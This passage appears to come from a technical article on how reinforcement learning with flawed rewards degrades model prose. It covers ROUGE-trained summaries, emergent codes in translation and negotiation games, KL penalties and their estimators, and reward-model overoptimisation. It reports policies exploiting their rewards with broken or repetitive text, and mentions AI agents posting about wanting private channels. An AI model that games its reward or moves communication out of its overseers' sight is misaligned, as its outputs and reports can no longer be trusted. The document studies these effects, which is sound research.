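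In the human summary, Lewis Hamilton "has out-qualified and finished ahead of" his team-mate Nico Rosberg at every race. The fragments about Button score points because they reproduce eight words of that sentence in the right order, with small gaps, which ROUGE-L rewards. The full stop in the middle and the wrong driver at the start barely lower the score.

Raters most often complained that the reward-only model wrote short, truncated sentences towards the end of a summary. Paulus and colleagues also tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, but the summaries then almost always ran to the maximum length and often broke off mid-sentence.

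In their abstract, Paulus and colleagues report a ROUGE-1 score of 41.16 and add that human evaluation showed higher-quality summaries, but these results come from different models. The model trained only on the reward scored 41.16, and raters found its summaries the least readable of all. The summaries they rated well came from the model that scored 39.87.

### The mixed loss

The better-rated model came from a loss that combines reinforcement learning with continued imitation:

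L_mixed = γ × L_rl + (1 − γ) × L_ml

L_ml is the ordinary imitation loss, the total surprise of the tokens in the human summary. L_rl is the difference between the two rewards multiplied by the log-probability of the sampled summary:

L_rl = (reward of greedy summary − reward of sampled summary) × Σ ln p(sampled tokens)

Lowering L_rl is an ordinary policy-gradient update. Paulus and colleagues set γ to 0.9984, which gives L_rl 624 times the weight of the imitation loss, L_ml. Imitation matters more than this ratio would indicate, because the ratio mainly compensates for a difference in scale. L_rl contains a factor that is usually small, the difference between two ROUGE scores, while L_ml adds up the full surprisal of every token.

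The imitation term raises the probability of the human wording, which leaves less probability for strings of stray full stops. It does this without scoring the text the policy writes. Paulus and colleagues chose this term because they expected a language model to capture readability better than word overlap does.

The mixed loss kept 1.57 of the 2.86 points that the reward alone had added to ROUGE-1, and readability was slightly higher than with pure imitation. That difference of 0.28 points on a ten-point scale may be noise, since Paulus and colleagues give no margin of error. The 2.58-point fall in readability under the reward alone is much less likely to be noise.

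The ratings also understate the policies' tendency to repeat themselves, because Paulus and colleagues generated the test summaries with a block on any three-word sequence that had already occurred in the same summary. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Semantic Rewards for Abstractive Summarization* (2019), Li, Lei and colleagues trained a similar model with the same mixed loss and generated summaries without the block. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, 66.82% of the five-word sequences in its summaries were repeats.

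Li and colleagues did not publish the corresponding figure for imitation alone, so it is unclear how much of this repetition was there before reinforcement learning. They also replaced ROUGE with BERTScore, which compares words by the vectors a pretrained language model assigns them in context, so a paraphrase can score well. With this reward and no imitation term, repeats fell to 22.03%. Human judges found the resulting summaries more fluent than those from the mixed loss in 54.0% of comparisons and less fluent in 31.7%.

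BERTScore also detects some of the damage that ROUGE misses. When Li and colleagues trained with ROUGE as the only reward, ROUGE-L rose from 29.46 to 33.89 while BERTScore fell from 62.77 to 60.11.

### French to German through English

Unlike a summary, which is meant for human readers, the policy's English in the experiment from *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* went only to another model. The policy translated a French photo caption into English, and the second model translated that English into German. The policy's reward was the log-probability that the second model gave to the correct German caption. The second model was trained at the same time to produce the correct caption from whatever English it received.

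The researchers had human English captions for the same photos and used them only for testing, so they could measure task success by the BLEU score of the German and drift by the BLEU score of the English.

| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| German model only, policy frozen | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both, task reward only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both, with image score | 14.20 | 26.23 |
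| Both, with language-model score | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Both, with language-model and image scores | 23.65 | 27.87 |

With the task reward alone, the German improved by 8.21 points, but the English lost more than half of its score. Training the German model with the policy frozen, which left the English unchanged, gave 6.07 of those points, so most of the gain did not depend on the English getting worse. Every version that held the English closer to human usage also produced better German.

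The messages became highly repetitive. For a picture of an old man in a black jacket looking at a table, the policy produced "a old teaching black watching on the table table table table table table". The message omits the word "man", but the German model still correctly produced "mann". The reward did not encourage the policy to produce the token that ends a message, and the policy tended to repeat the same word, so the researchers capped each message at the length of the French sentence.

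The policy also dropped many function words, the small words that mark a sentence's grammar. In a test on TED talks, it produced "to" only 22% of the time when the human translation contained it, and determiners such as "the" and "a" 57% of the time. The researchers suggest that the German model mainly needed the content of a message, so the policy could neglect its syntax. This explanation fits the results, but they did not test it separately.

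The meanings of some words changed too. In one training run, the policy began to use "punk" to mean "child". It did so in 15 of the 35 development-set captions whose human English contained "child", although nothing in the training data linked the two words. This can happen because both models learn. If the policy writes "punk" for a French *enfant*, the German model is trained on the word paired with *Kind* and raises the probability of that translation. The next "punk" then earns a higher reward, which makes the policy more likely to write it again. A picture of a child on a rock became "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken", and the German model translated this into a correct German sentence.

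### Adding English and pictures to the reward

The researchers tried to repair the English by adding two terms to the reward:

reward = ln p(German caption | message) + β_LM × ln p(message) + β_G × ln p(image | message)

The middle term is the score a separate language model gives the message, which is high for ordinary English. The last term comes from a model trained to match captions with photographs, and is high when the message fits the picture. The weights β_LM and β_G set how much these two terms count.

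With a language model trained on Wikipedia text, the English score recovered from 12.38 to 21.63, but much of the improvement was in grammar. The policy now produced "to" in 55% of the places where the human translation had it, up from 22%, and determiners in 72%, up from 57%. Nouns rose only from 38% to 39% and verbs from 17% to 18%, while adjectives fell from 32% to 21%. The message about the old man became "a old man in a jacket looking on the table", which reads much better but has lost the colour of the jacket. The policy also began adding quotation marks, which are common in language-model training text and rare in captions.

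Adding the image score raised the English score to 23.65. Nouns rose to 43%, verbs to 26% and adjectives to 33%, while "to" rose further to 62%. The jacket was black again, and the researchers found no case like "punk". Using the image score without the language model helped little, giving an English score of 14.20, because a caption can identify a photograph without being grammatical.

Training the language model on text closer to the task also helped. When it was trained on photo captions instead of Wikipedia, the English scored 25.05 without images and 26.24 with them, close to the original 27.18. Images added between one and two points with each of the four sets of language-model training text the researchers compared.

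The language model's score was a poor measure of these differences. The model assigned slightly higher probability to messages from the policy trained without images than to those from the policy trained with images, although the messages from the policy trained without images were further from the human captions. Perplexity under a fixed model has this weakness, which matters more once the score is part of the reward.

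### Bargaining over hats and balls

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, trained models to divide a few books, hats and balls by exchanging messages. Zhao and colleagues later used the same game. Each side has its own private values for the objects, worth 10 points in total, and its reward is the value of what it gets. If the two sides record different divisions at the end, both get nothing.

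A model trained to imitate human negotiators wrote fluent English but compromised too readily. Lewis and colleagues therefore let models practise against each other, with the points they scored as the reward. When the researchers updated both models, the dialogues diverged from human language. They report this in one sentence, without figures. *Deal of No Deal?*, Lewis's slides for a talk on the project, shows an exchange in which one side repeats "balls have zero to me to me to me" and the other answers with strings of "i" and full stops.

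It is unclear how much information these messages conveyed. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, explained at the time that repeating a word five times could mean five copies of an object. Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me to me to* quotes a report in The Atlantic, where a Facebook spokesperson said that such conversations sometimes still ended in a deal. A deal requires matching divisions, so the models must have coordinated somehow. But they could have done this by settling into a habitual split, regardless of what they wrote, and Lewis and colleagues did not report testing whether the number of repetitions made any difference.

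Lewis and colleagues kept the model's language close to human language in two ways. First, they updated only one of the two models, so its partner, a frozen model of human negotiators, could not learn a new code. Second, after every four reinforcement-learning updates they made one ordinary update on human dialogues, alternating between the two objectives that the mixed loss combines in a single step. With these measures, the policy's perplexity on human messages rose only from 5.47 to 5.86, about 0.07 nats per token. They point out that even this small change need not mean worse English, because a tougher negotiator also makes different offers.

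The policy's English stayed mostly intact, but it negotiated less successfully with people. Its average score against the frozen partner rose from 5.4 to 7.1. Against people it fell from 4.7 to 4.3, because the share of negotiations that ended in agreement dropped from 76.5% to 67.3%. Models trained or run to maximise their points tended to rephrase the same demand every turn, which worked on the simulated partner but led people to walk away.

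Lewis and colleagues also tested a version that simulated possible continuations of the dialogue before choosing each message. It often began messages with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, so these phrases no longer signalled agreement. In the human dialogues, such openings usually came just before the end, so they predicted acceptance.

### "Facebook shuts down robots"

Facebook announced the work in a June 2017 blog post, where it described the divergence by saying that the agents had "developed their own language for negotiating". By the end of July, news coverage focused on this remark. The Telegraph ran a headline saying Facebook had shut down robots after they invented their own language, and according to The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017), the Australian channel Seven News called it an "artificial intelligence emergency". Gizmodo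 quoted another site's claim that engineers had panicked and pulled the plug.

Mike Lewis told the fact-checking site Snopes that there had been no panic and that the project had not stopped. In some early runs, the researchers had rewarded the models only for achieving their goal, not for using good English. They ended those runs and changed the training because they wanted bots that could talk to people. Batra gave the same explanation: "There was no reward to sticking to English language."

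The episode returned to the news in February 2026, when agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI programs, posted about wanting private channels. Kahn's *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (2026) distinguishes the two cases. The Facebook models changed their language because training reinforced whatever earned points. The Moltbook agents ran on models that were no longer learning, so their posts probably imitated science fiction and human forum talk.

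### Which reward permits which damage

The faults in these experiments fall into four groups, each of which depends on something that the reward did not count.

| Damage | Example | Feature of the reward that allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated sentences | "Button has out-qualified." | Matching words score even if they do not form a sentence |
| Repetition | "table table table" | Extra words cost little or nothing, and stopping earns nothing |
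| Dropped function words | "to" missing in 78% of its places | The scoring model can recover the content without them |
| Shifted meanings | "punk" for "child" | The scoring model learns together with the policy |

Repetition is the least clear-cut of the four. ROUGE-L takes length into account, so a repeated phrase lowers the score a little, but evidently not enough to prevent repetition in Li and colleagues' summaries. Repetition can also occur across texts, as with the stock praise in the film reviews. Copying from the source is not in the table because the copied sentences are fluent.

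Lazaridou and colleagues call the first three faults structural drift and the fourth semantic drift. Both occurred in their game with two pictures. When they fine-tuned a caption writer only on whether the listener chose the right picture, one of its messages became "it is camping camping", followed by more repetitions of "camping". The accuracy of the listener trained with the caption writer rose from 77% to 82%, while that of human listeners fell from 78% to 62%. Guessing would give 50%.

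They also identified a fault that can't be detected by reading the sentences alone, which they call pragmatic drift. They restricted a speaker to captions that people had written for the target picture, so every message was fluent and true. As they let training change more of the speaker and listener, the trained listener's success rate rose from 88% to 96%, while human listeners' success rate fell from 92% to 88%. In one case, the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. The trained listener still picked the right one, so the two models had apparently given the sentence an additional meaning.

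Freezing the scoring model prevents it from developing a shared code with the model being trained, but this doesn't solve every problem. With a frozen listener, human success rose from 69% to 75% for a speaker that also had a KL penalty, but fell from 71% to 68% for a speaker that kept learning from human captions. Freezing also doesn't prevent structural faults. ROUGE is a fixed formula, and training on it still produced the summary that ended in "In. . . And."

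## The penalty for moving away from the original model

The KL penalty is the most common safeguard against this kind of damage. It lowers a text's reward in proportion to how much more probable the text is under the policy than under the reference model. Nobody has to list faults in advance, because the reference model is a model of human text and gives a truncated sentence or a missing "to" a low probability. Repetition is harder to prevent this way, because once a loop has begun, the reference model gives further repetition a fairly high probability.

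### The penalised reward

With π for the policy, ρ for the reference model and r for the task reward, training maximises the average of

R(text) = r(text) − β × ln( π(text) / ρ(text) )

Suppose β is 0.1 and the policy writes a certain review four times as often as the reference model. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39, so the penalty lowers the review's reward by 0.14. A review that the policy writes less often than the reference model gets a small bonus instead. The average penalty over everything the policy writes is β × KL(π ‖ ρ).

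The penalty came to language models from music generation. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trained a recurrent network to predict the next note of a melody, then fine-tuned it with rewards for following rules of music theory, such as staying in key and not repeating a note too often. These rules cover only a small part of what makes a tune, so a policy could satisfy them with music that nobody would write. The training objective therefore included a second term, computed from a frozen copy of the original network, which kept the policy close to the melodies in the training data. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the same constraint to GPT-2, replacing the rules with a reward model trained on human choices.

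Written out, the penalty contains two separate incentives:

−β × KL(π ‖ ρ) = β × average of ln ρ(text) + β × entropy of π

The average of ln ρ(text) is high when the policy writes text to which the reference model assigns high probability. The language-model score in the French-to-German experiment was a reward of this type. Used alone, such a reward favours the single most probable text, which may well be a loop. Entropy, the average of −ln π(text), is high when the policy spreads its probability over many texts, so it discourages the policy from settling on one.

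### The best policy under the penalty

The penalised objective has an exact solution. Define a new distribution by multiplying the reference model's probability for each text by a factor that grows with the reward:

π*(text) = ρ(text) × exp( r(text) / β ) / Z

Z is the sum of ρ(text) × exp(r(text)/β) over all texts, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives r = β ln(π*/ρ) + β ln Z. If we put this into the penalised reward and average over the policy's texts, ρ cancels:

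average of R = β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

Z does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the average is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π*. Under π*, each additional β of reward multiplies a text's probability relative to other texts by e, or about 2.7, compared with the reference model.

In the three-continuation example, the fluent neutral review, the fluent positive review and the repetition of "great" start with probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 and earn rewards of 0.2, 0.8 and 1.0. The formula gives the following optimal policies:

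| β | Fluent, neutral | Fluent, positive | "great" repeated | Mean reward | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 70% | 25% | 5% | 0.39 | 0 |
| 1 | 55% | 36% | 9% | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| 0.25 | 15% | 59% | 26% | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 0.3% | 40% | 59% | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| No penalty | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.00 | 3.00 |

Without a penalty, repetition grew until it made up nearly all of the output. The penalty gives training a stopping point. At the optimum for β = 0.25, all three continuations have the same penalised reward, 0.59, so none has an advantage over the others and the average update is zero.

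The penalty also gives the starting probabilities a lasting effect. Under reward alone, the initial rarity of broken text only delays the point at which it dominates, but in the formula for π* the starting probability remains a factor however long training continues. At β = 0.1, the repetition ends up about one and a half times as common as the fluent positive review. If the repetition had started at 0.22%, the rate at which Holtzman and colleagues found loops in sampled text, it would end up about one fifteenth as common as the review, and would become more common only if β were below roughly 0.04.

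Still, no value of β in the table removes the repetition, and every reduction in β makes it more common. After 50 steps, the unpenalised run had a mean reward of 0.77 with only 6% repetition, whereas the optimum for β = 0.25 has almost the same reward with 26%. At that point the unpenalised run was about 0.9 nats from the reference model, further than the penalised optimum at 0.71. The penalised optimum has the smallest divergence possible for its reward, and reaching that minimum involves producing some broken text.

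### Fine-tuning as Bayesian updating

The formula for π* has the form of Bayes' rule, in which a prior probability multiplied by the strength of the evidence gives a posterior probability. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference model as the prior, a belief about what text looks like before the task is known, and the factor exp(r/β) as evidence about which texts meet the requirement. In this interpretation, training approximates the posterior.

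Korbak and colleagues argue that the KL penalty is part of the goal of fine-tuning, and would be needed even if the reward had no errors to guard against. Without the penalty, the optimal policy gives all of its probability to the highest-scoring text, or divides it among several that tie for first place. They call this distribution collapse. It would happen even with a perfect judge. If the judge preferred one excellent review by the smallest margin, the optimal policy would write that review every time. They conclude that a reward by itself is the wrong specification for a language model, which ought to represent a whole distribution of acceptable texts.

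That is a good reason to include such a penalty, but it does not determine the size of β. Halving β squares the evidence factor, as if the same evidence had arrived twice, and Bayes' rule does not determine how many times to count a classifier's score. Faults in the prior or the evidence also carry over to the posterior. At β = 0.1, the correct posterior in the example consists mostly of repetition, because repetitive text scores higher. The theorem also describes only the optimum, which a real training run may not reach.

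### Ziegler's continuation experiments

Ziegler and colleagues measured how far the reward from a real run falls short of the optimal policy's. Their policy continued book excerpts of 32 to 64 tokens for another 24 tokens. For a controlled test, they used a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and a known reward, the log odds that the text was positive according to a classifier trained on Amazon reviews. This let them estimate the optimal policy's reward by sampling many continuations from the reference model and weighting each by exp(r/β).

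The reward rose steadily with KL divergence from the original model. After two million training episodes, the policies earned much less reward than the estimated optimum at the same divergence, though longer training closed most of the gap. At large divergences the reward was still rising, but the optimum could no longer be estimated because the original model almost never produces the texts that such a policy usually produces. Ziegler and colleagues note that the samples became less natural as the reward increased, but the plot does not measure fluency.

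Choosing β turned out to be awkward. Runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore set a target divergence and adjusted β during training:

e = (KL − target) / target, limited to the range −0.2 to 0.2

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × e)

The controller raises β by up to 2% per update when the policy is too far from the original model, and lowers it by up to 2% when the policy is too close. Doubling β takes at least 35 updates, so the controller corrects a persistent drift but does little about a sudden one.

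"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" used a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 for its main experiments, with rewards learned from people's choices of the happiest or most vividly descriptive of four continuations. The target KL divergence from the reference model was 10 nats for happy text and 6 nats for descriptive text. At 10 nats, a typical continuation sampled from the policy is about 22,000 times more probable under the policy than under the reference model. Spread evenly over 24 tokens, that is a factor of only about 1.5 per token.

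With 5,000 human choices as training data, people preferred the tuned policy's continuation to the original model's for 88% of excerpts when judging happiness and 86% when judging descriptiveness. These judgments don't directly measure fluency. The published samples read like ordinary popular fiction, though the reward's effect is visible in a police station scene, where the officer smiles in all three printed continuations.

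Without the penalty, the distribution of the policy trained on the review classifier collapsed almost entirely onto nonsense. In the published samples, the policy wrote the same thing after every excerpt: "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier rated its output 99.97% positive.

Ziegler and colleagues also tried replacing the penalty with an entropy bonus, which still rewards the model for spreading its probability across many outputs but no longer rewards text that was probable under the original model. The output became more varied but was still gibberish, with phrases such as "Love this ride instantly tightly". The classifier's average score was about the same in both cases.

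The KL penalty can keep text fluent even when the reward is the opposite of the intended one, as a programming error showed. A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward, which would normally have produced incoherent text, but it also reversed the sign of the penalty. The policy therefore learned to produce text that people would rate lowest while staying close to natural language. Because the instructions told raters to mark down sexually explicit text, the policy soon wrote nothing else, whatever the excerpt was about.

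### What the film reviews measured

Ramamurthy and colleagues compared training with and without the penalty on their film-review task, using perplexity and human ratings. The figures below come from the revised version of their study, which reports a classifier score of 0.838 and a perplexity of 41.9 for PPO without a penalty. The first version reported 0.847 and 40.7. Each policy's coherence rating is the average of 300 judgments on a five-point scale.

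| Policy | Classifier score | Perplexity | Rated coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained GPT-2 | 0.489 | 32.2 | 3.60 |
| Imitation of positive reviews | 0.539 | 35.5 | 3.51 |
| PPO with penalty | 0.602 | 33.8 | 3.46 |
| PPO without discounting | 0.651 | 41.0 | not rated |
| PPO without penalty | 0.838 | 41.9 | 3.16 |

With the penalty, PPO improved the score about a third as much as it did without one, and perplexity rose by 1.6 instead of 9.7. Penalised PPO also changed perplexity less than imitation did and earned a higher score. Removing the penalty lowered raters' coherence scores by 0.30, a statistically significant difference, while the gap of 0.14 between the penalised policy and the untrained model could easily be due to chance. The raters often disagreed, so their average scores should be read with some caution.

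Human-written continuations scored 4.13 for coherence, well above the score of the model before fine-tuning. The penalty can at best preserve the fluency of the reference model, which here was a small GPT-2 with 117 million parameters.

The starting value of 32 already suggested that the perplexity column measures how well each policy predicts human reviews, and a later study of the same task supports this reading. *Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM* (Chang, Brantley and colleagues, 2023), which shares two researchers with the earlier study, uses "perplexity" for the tuned model's score on human reference texts and "output perplexity" for a separate measure of the text the model writes. The rise in perplexity also fits this reading. If the column measured the policy's own reviews under a fixed model, the value should have fallen as the policy filled them with "I highly recommend".

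If so, removing the penalty moved the policy about 0.21 nats per token further from the human reviews. Part of that shift is due to sentiment, because many of the human reviews are hostile and a policy trained to praise every film must predict them poorly even if its own sentences are flawless. The coherence ratings are better evidence that the writing itself got worse.

Discounting shrinks the final reward for tokens written long before the end of the text. With the factor of 0.95 that Ramamurthy and colleagues describe as their standard setting, the first of 48 tokens receives about 9% of the reward. In the table's run without discounting, where every token received the full amount, the classifier score rose slightly and perplexity rose almost as high as in the run with no penalty. They list this as a separate test from removing the penalty, so the penalty was apparently still in place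 and evidently did not determine the level of drift by itself. The result is relevant to current practice because methods such as GRPO give every token of a response the same undiscounted credit.

The trade-off between a moderate penalty and none is mostly unknown. In the first version of the study, target divergences from 0.05 to 1.0 all led to classifier scores between 0.58 and 0.61 and perplexities between 33.2 and 33.6. The next setting had no limit at all. The results may have varied so little because the runs were short. They had 50 rounds of updates, and if the controller acted once per round, changing β by at most 4% each time, it could not have cut β to less than about an eighth of its starting value.

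### What a divergence budget can buy

The penalty applies to the total divergence over the whole text and doesn't limit the divergence at any single token. For example, if the reference model gives "greatly" a probability of 0.001 after "The film was", a policy that always writes it there adds ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, to its divergence. Under a target of 10 nats, this leaves 3.1 nats for the rest of the text, which is plenty if the rest is ordinary. A policy that instead shifts the tone of every sentence slightly could have the same total divergence without making a grammatical error in every text.

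Whether the error produces a net gain in reward depends on β. When Ziegler and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, they scaled the reward to have a standard deviation of 1 on the original model's output and set β to 0.03. At that setting, the penalty for 6.9 nats is 0.21, so an ungrammatical word would produce a net gain if it raised the reward by more than 0.21 standard deviations.

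Loops incur an even smaller penalty. If a policy always writes one fixed text, its divergence equals the negative log-probability of that text under the reference model. Holtzman and colleagues measured the perplexity of human text at about 12.4. A 48-token review with that perplexity gives a divergence of roughly 121 nats, while the 48-token loop used earlier to illustrate perplexity gives about 8 nats. A limit of 10 nats would therefore allow a policy that always writes the loop but not one that always writes the review.

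The penalty is smaller for the desirable solution than for either alternative. If a quarter of the reference model's reviews are positive, a policy that writes only those, in their usual variety, has a divergence of ln 4, or about 1.4 nats. As long as such texts can earn nearly as much reward as the loop, the penalty steers the policy towards them. It no longer does so when the remaining reward is available only in broken text.

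The penalty relies on the original model being able to write something sensible for the task. Ramamurthy and colleagues found that where it could not, the penalty pushed the policy towards nonsense. In one task the model had to form a sentence from a list of words, such as "man", "throw" and "frisbee", and in another it had to describe highlighted cells of a table. The original model did both very badly, and the policies trained from it learned to repeat parts of their input. On the word-list task, the researchers subtracted 1 from the reward when a policy copied from the prompt, but policies that had not first been trained on human examples still learned to exploit the reward.

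When the researchers trained the model on human examples first and used that version as the reference model, the copying was no longer a problem. They attribute the improvement to the better reference model. But the change also gave the policy a better starting point, and the experiments do not separate the two effects. Either effect would explain why developers usually teach a model the task by imitation before they apply a reward.

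### Errors in estimating the divergence

Programs can only estimate the divergence, using the tokens sampled during training. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, examined two formulas in common use. For a sampled token, let u be its probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy:

K1 = −ln u

K3 = u − 1 − ln u

Suppose the policy gives "great" a probability of 0.5, the reference model gives it 0.25, and all other words count as one alternative. If the sampled word is "great", K1 is 0.69 and K3 is 0.19. If it is another word, K1 is −0.41 and K3 is 0.09. Both formulas average 0.144, the true divergence, but many programs use K3 because it varies much less and is never negative.

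An estimate of the penalty that is correct on average can still train the model incorrectly, because an update uses the gradient of the estimate. The result depends on whether the program subtracts the estimate from the reward and treats it as a constant, as in PPO, or adds it to the loss and differentiates it, as in GRPO. Shah and colleagues compared the resulting gradients with the true gradient when every update uses fresh samples from the current policy. They then trained two language models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on 7,500 mathematics problems.

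| Estimator | Placed in | Gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | Correct on average | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | Zero on average | Unstable |
| K3 | Reward | Biased | Collapsed |
| K3 | Loss | Biased | Stable |

With K1 in the loss, the penalty has no effect on average. The derivative of ln(π/ρ) is ∇ ln π, which averages to zero over the policy's own samples. Subtracting a baseline from the reward leaves the average update unchanged for the same reason. Raising β therefore only adds noise to the updates.

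Using K3 in the reward is worse because it can push the policy further from the reference model. Suppose a word's probability is 0.25 under the reference model but has fallen to 0.1 under the policy. K1 would be −0.92, and subtracting it would raise the reward and help the word recover. K3 is 0.58, so subtracting it lowers the reward, which makes the word rarer and the next deduction larger. This feedback is a plausible explanation for the collapse.

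Putting K3 in the loss, as GRPO usually does, gives a gradient that is biased in a way that matters for fluency. The gradient is the average of −u × ∇ ln π over the sampled tokens. Averaging over the policy's choice of token cancels the policy's own probability in u, leaving the gradient of KL(ρ ‖ π) for the next token, which is the intended divergence reversed. The reversed divergence mainly penalises a policy for lowering the probability of words the reference model would use, and only lightly penalises new, improbable ones. If a policy raises the probability of "greatly" from 0.001 to 0.5, the intended divergence at that point is 2.8 nats, while the reversed one is 0.7. The usual GRPO penalty therefore guards less against strange wording than its description suggests.

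Shah and colleagues got better results with K1 in the reward than with the biased arrangements, both on mathematics and on tasks outside the training domain. They compared stability and task performance, so any advantage for the prose is inferred from the gradients. Their correctness result also holds only for fresh samples, because once a program takes several update steps on one batch, none of the four arrangements gives the exact gradient.

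### Dropping the penalty when answers can be checked

Many developers who train models on mathematics and code have removed the penalty altogether. The argument for removing it concerns one of the three purposes that Ziegler and colleagues gave for it, keeping the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model learned to judge. A program that compares a final answer with the correct one doesn't need this protection, because it has no training data and works equally well on any kind of text. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* and set β to zero. They add that a run without a reference model needs less memory and computation.

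*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to drop the penalty: a model that learns to reason at length has to move far from its starting distribution, so penalizing that movement works against the purpose of the training. Their 32-billion-parameter model, trained without the penalty, scored 50% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. They also changed several other parts of the algorithm, so it is unclear how much dropping the penalty contributed to the score. Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove that a larger permitted divergence allows a higher rate of correct answers, which in principle also supports dropping the penalty.

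The other purposes that Ziegler and colleagues named still apply when the reward is an answer check. The penalty spreads the policy's output over many texts and encourages coherence, which the reward does not require. An answer check ignores the wording of everything before the answer. If garbled derivations end in the right number as often as clear ones, the check does not favor the clear ones, and when β is zero, neither does anything else in the objective. The nonstandard wording that Sullivan and Koller describe in recent models is the kind of change that an answer check does not penalize.

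There is also evidence that some penalty helps the training itself. *ProRL* (2025), a study of unusually long training runs, kept the penalty and found that it helped maintain stability and entropy. It attributes its disagreement with those who drop the penalty to the choice of starting model. They often begin with a model fresh from pretraining, whose habits are not worth preserving, while the *ProRL* runs began with a model that already wrote coherent reasoning. Shah and colleagues found that a penalty can stabilise training on text from outdated versions of the model, which is common when separate machines generate the text and update the model.

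These experiments compared answers and stability but largely did not measure the effect on fluency. *ProRL* periodically replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the policy, because the penalty had begun to dominate the updates and slow progress. This may weaken any protection the penalty gives fluency. Each replacement resets the divergence to zero, so a policy that moves a few nats between replacements can end up any distance from the original model, which learned to write from human text, without the penalty ever becoming large.

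## When the reward is an imperfect stand-in for good writing

Unlike an answer check, a reward model trained on human choices is sensitive to wording, because people tend to choose text that is easier to read. But it measures good writing imperfectly, and only for the kinds of text it was trained on. Training on either reward can harm the prose, though in different ways.

Goodhart's law applies to both cases. Its popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* quotes the original wording, from Charles Goodhart's work on British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

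The starting model's correct solutions are usually readable too, because it learned both correctness and readability from human text. After long training with a reward that checks only the answer, correct solutions may no longer be readable, even though the check still measures correctness accurately. The reward doesn't directly penalize readability. By the covariance result of Cheng and colleagues, clumsy wording spreads only if it happens to correlate with right answers.

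When the reward comes from a preference model, training can weaken the link between the score and what people prefer. At first, training improves the prose because clumsy wording lowers the score. As training continues, the policy moves towards texts that the preference model overrates, and some of these are badly written. Collecting more human comparisons can improve a preference model, but adding more arithmetic problems won't make an answer check measure style.

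### Summaries that people stopped preferring

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, followed this reversal with human judges. They collected about 65,000 choices between two summaries of the same Reddit post and trained a reward model r to predict them. For a chosen summary a and a rejected summary b, training minimises

loss = −ln( 1 / (1 + exp( r(b) − r(a) )) )

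The difference between two scores is therefore the predicted log odds that a person will choose the first summary. A difference of 1 means a predicted probability of 73%. The researchers then used PPO with a KL penalty to train a policy to write higher-scoring summaries, starting from one that had already been trained on human-written summaries.

Moderate optimisation worked well. People preferred summaries from a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to those written by the posts' authors in 61% of cases, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that was trained only by imitation. Policies trained on the reward also got higher ratings for coherence, which the raters' instructions defined as how easy a summary is to read on its own.

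To find the limit, the researchers trained a series of policies with different penalty weights against an earlier version of the reward model, then had people compare the policies' summaries with human ones. As the penalty weakened, people's preference for the policies' summaries first rose and then fell. Eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preferences.

One post was about a landlord who had left a fridge broken for a month. A policy that had moved 250 nats from its starting point summarised it as "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and ended with "pls halp". It used the same template, including the misspelling "postponees", for a post about a password left saved on a work computer and for one by a man who wanted to learn gymnastics.

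Stiennon and colleagues point out that these summaries still give the rough gist of the post, so optimizing the score preserved content better than form. The samples come from an extreme case. If the summaries kept to the task's limit of 48 tokens, 250 nats is more than 5 nats per token, compared with about 0.4 for the happy continuations that Ziegler and colleagues trained. Text from the point where human preference peaked would look much more normal.

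Optimisation also made other measures less informative. When people compared two summaries from models trained by imitation, ROUGE matched their choice about 57% of the time. For summaries from policies trained on human feedback, this fell to about 50%, or chance. Log-probability under the imitation-trained model, the quantity behind perplexity, also did no better than chance on these summaries, while the reward model still matched people's choices 62% of the time. Perplexity is evidently a poor predictor of which of two reasonably good summaries people will prefer.

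### The overoptimisation curve

Mapping this rise and fall in detail would take a very large number of human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model trained on human comparisons of responses to instructions. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels, then used PPO to train a policy to raise a proxy's score, in most runs without a KL penalty.

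The researchers found that the gold score rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, this formula fitted the curve well:

R(d) = d × (α − β ln d)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy, measured in standard deviations. The coefficients α and β come from fitting the curve. The weight of the KL penalty is also written β, but it is a different quantity.

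The peak lies where the slope is zero:

α − β ln d − β = 0, so d = exp( α/β − 1 )

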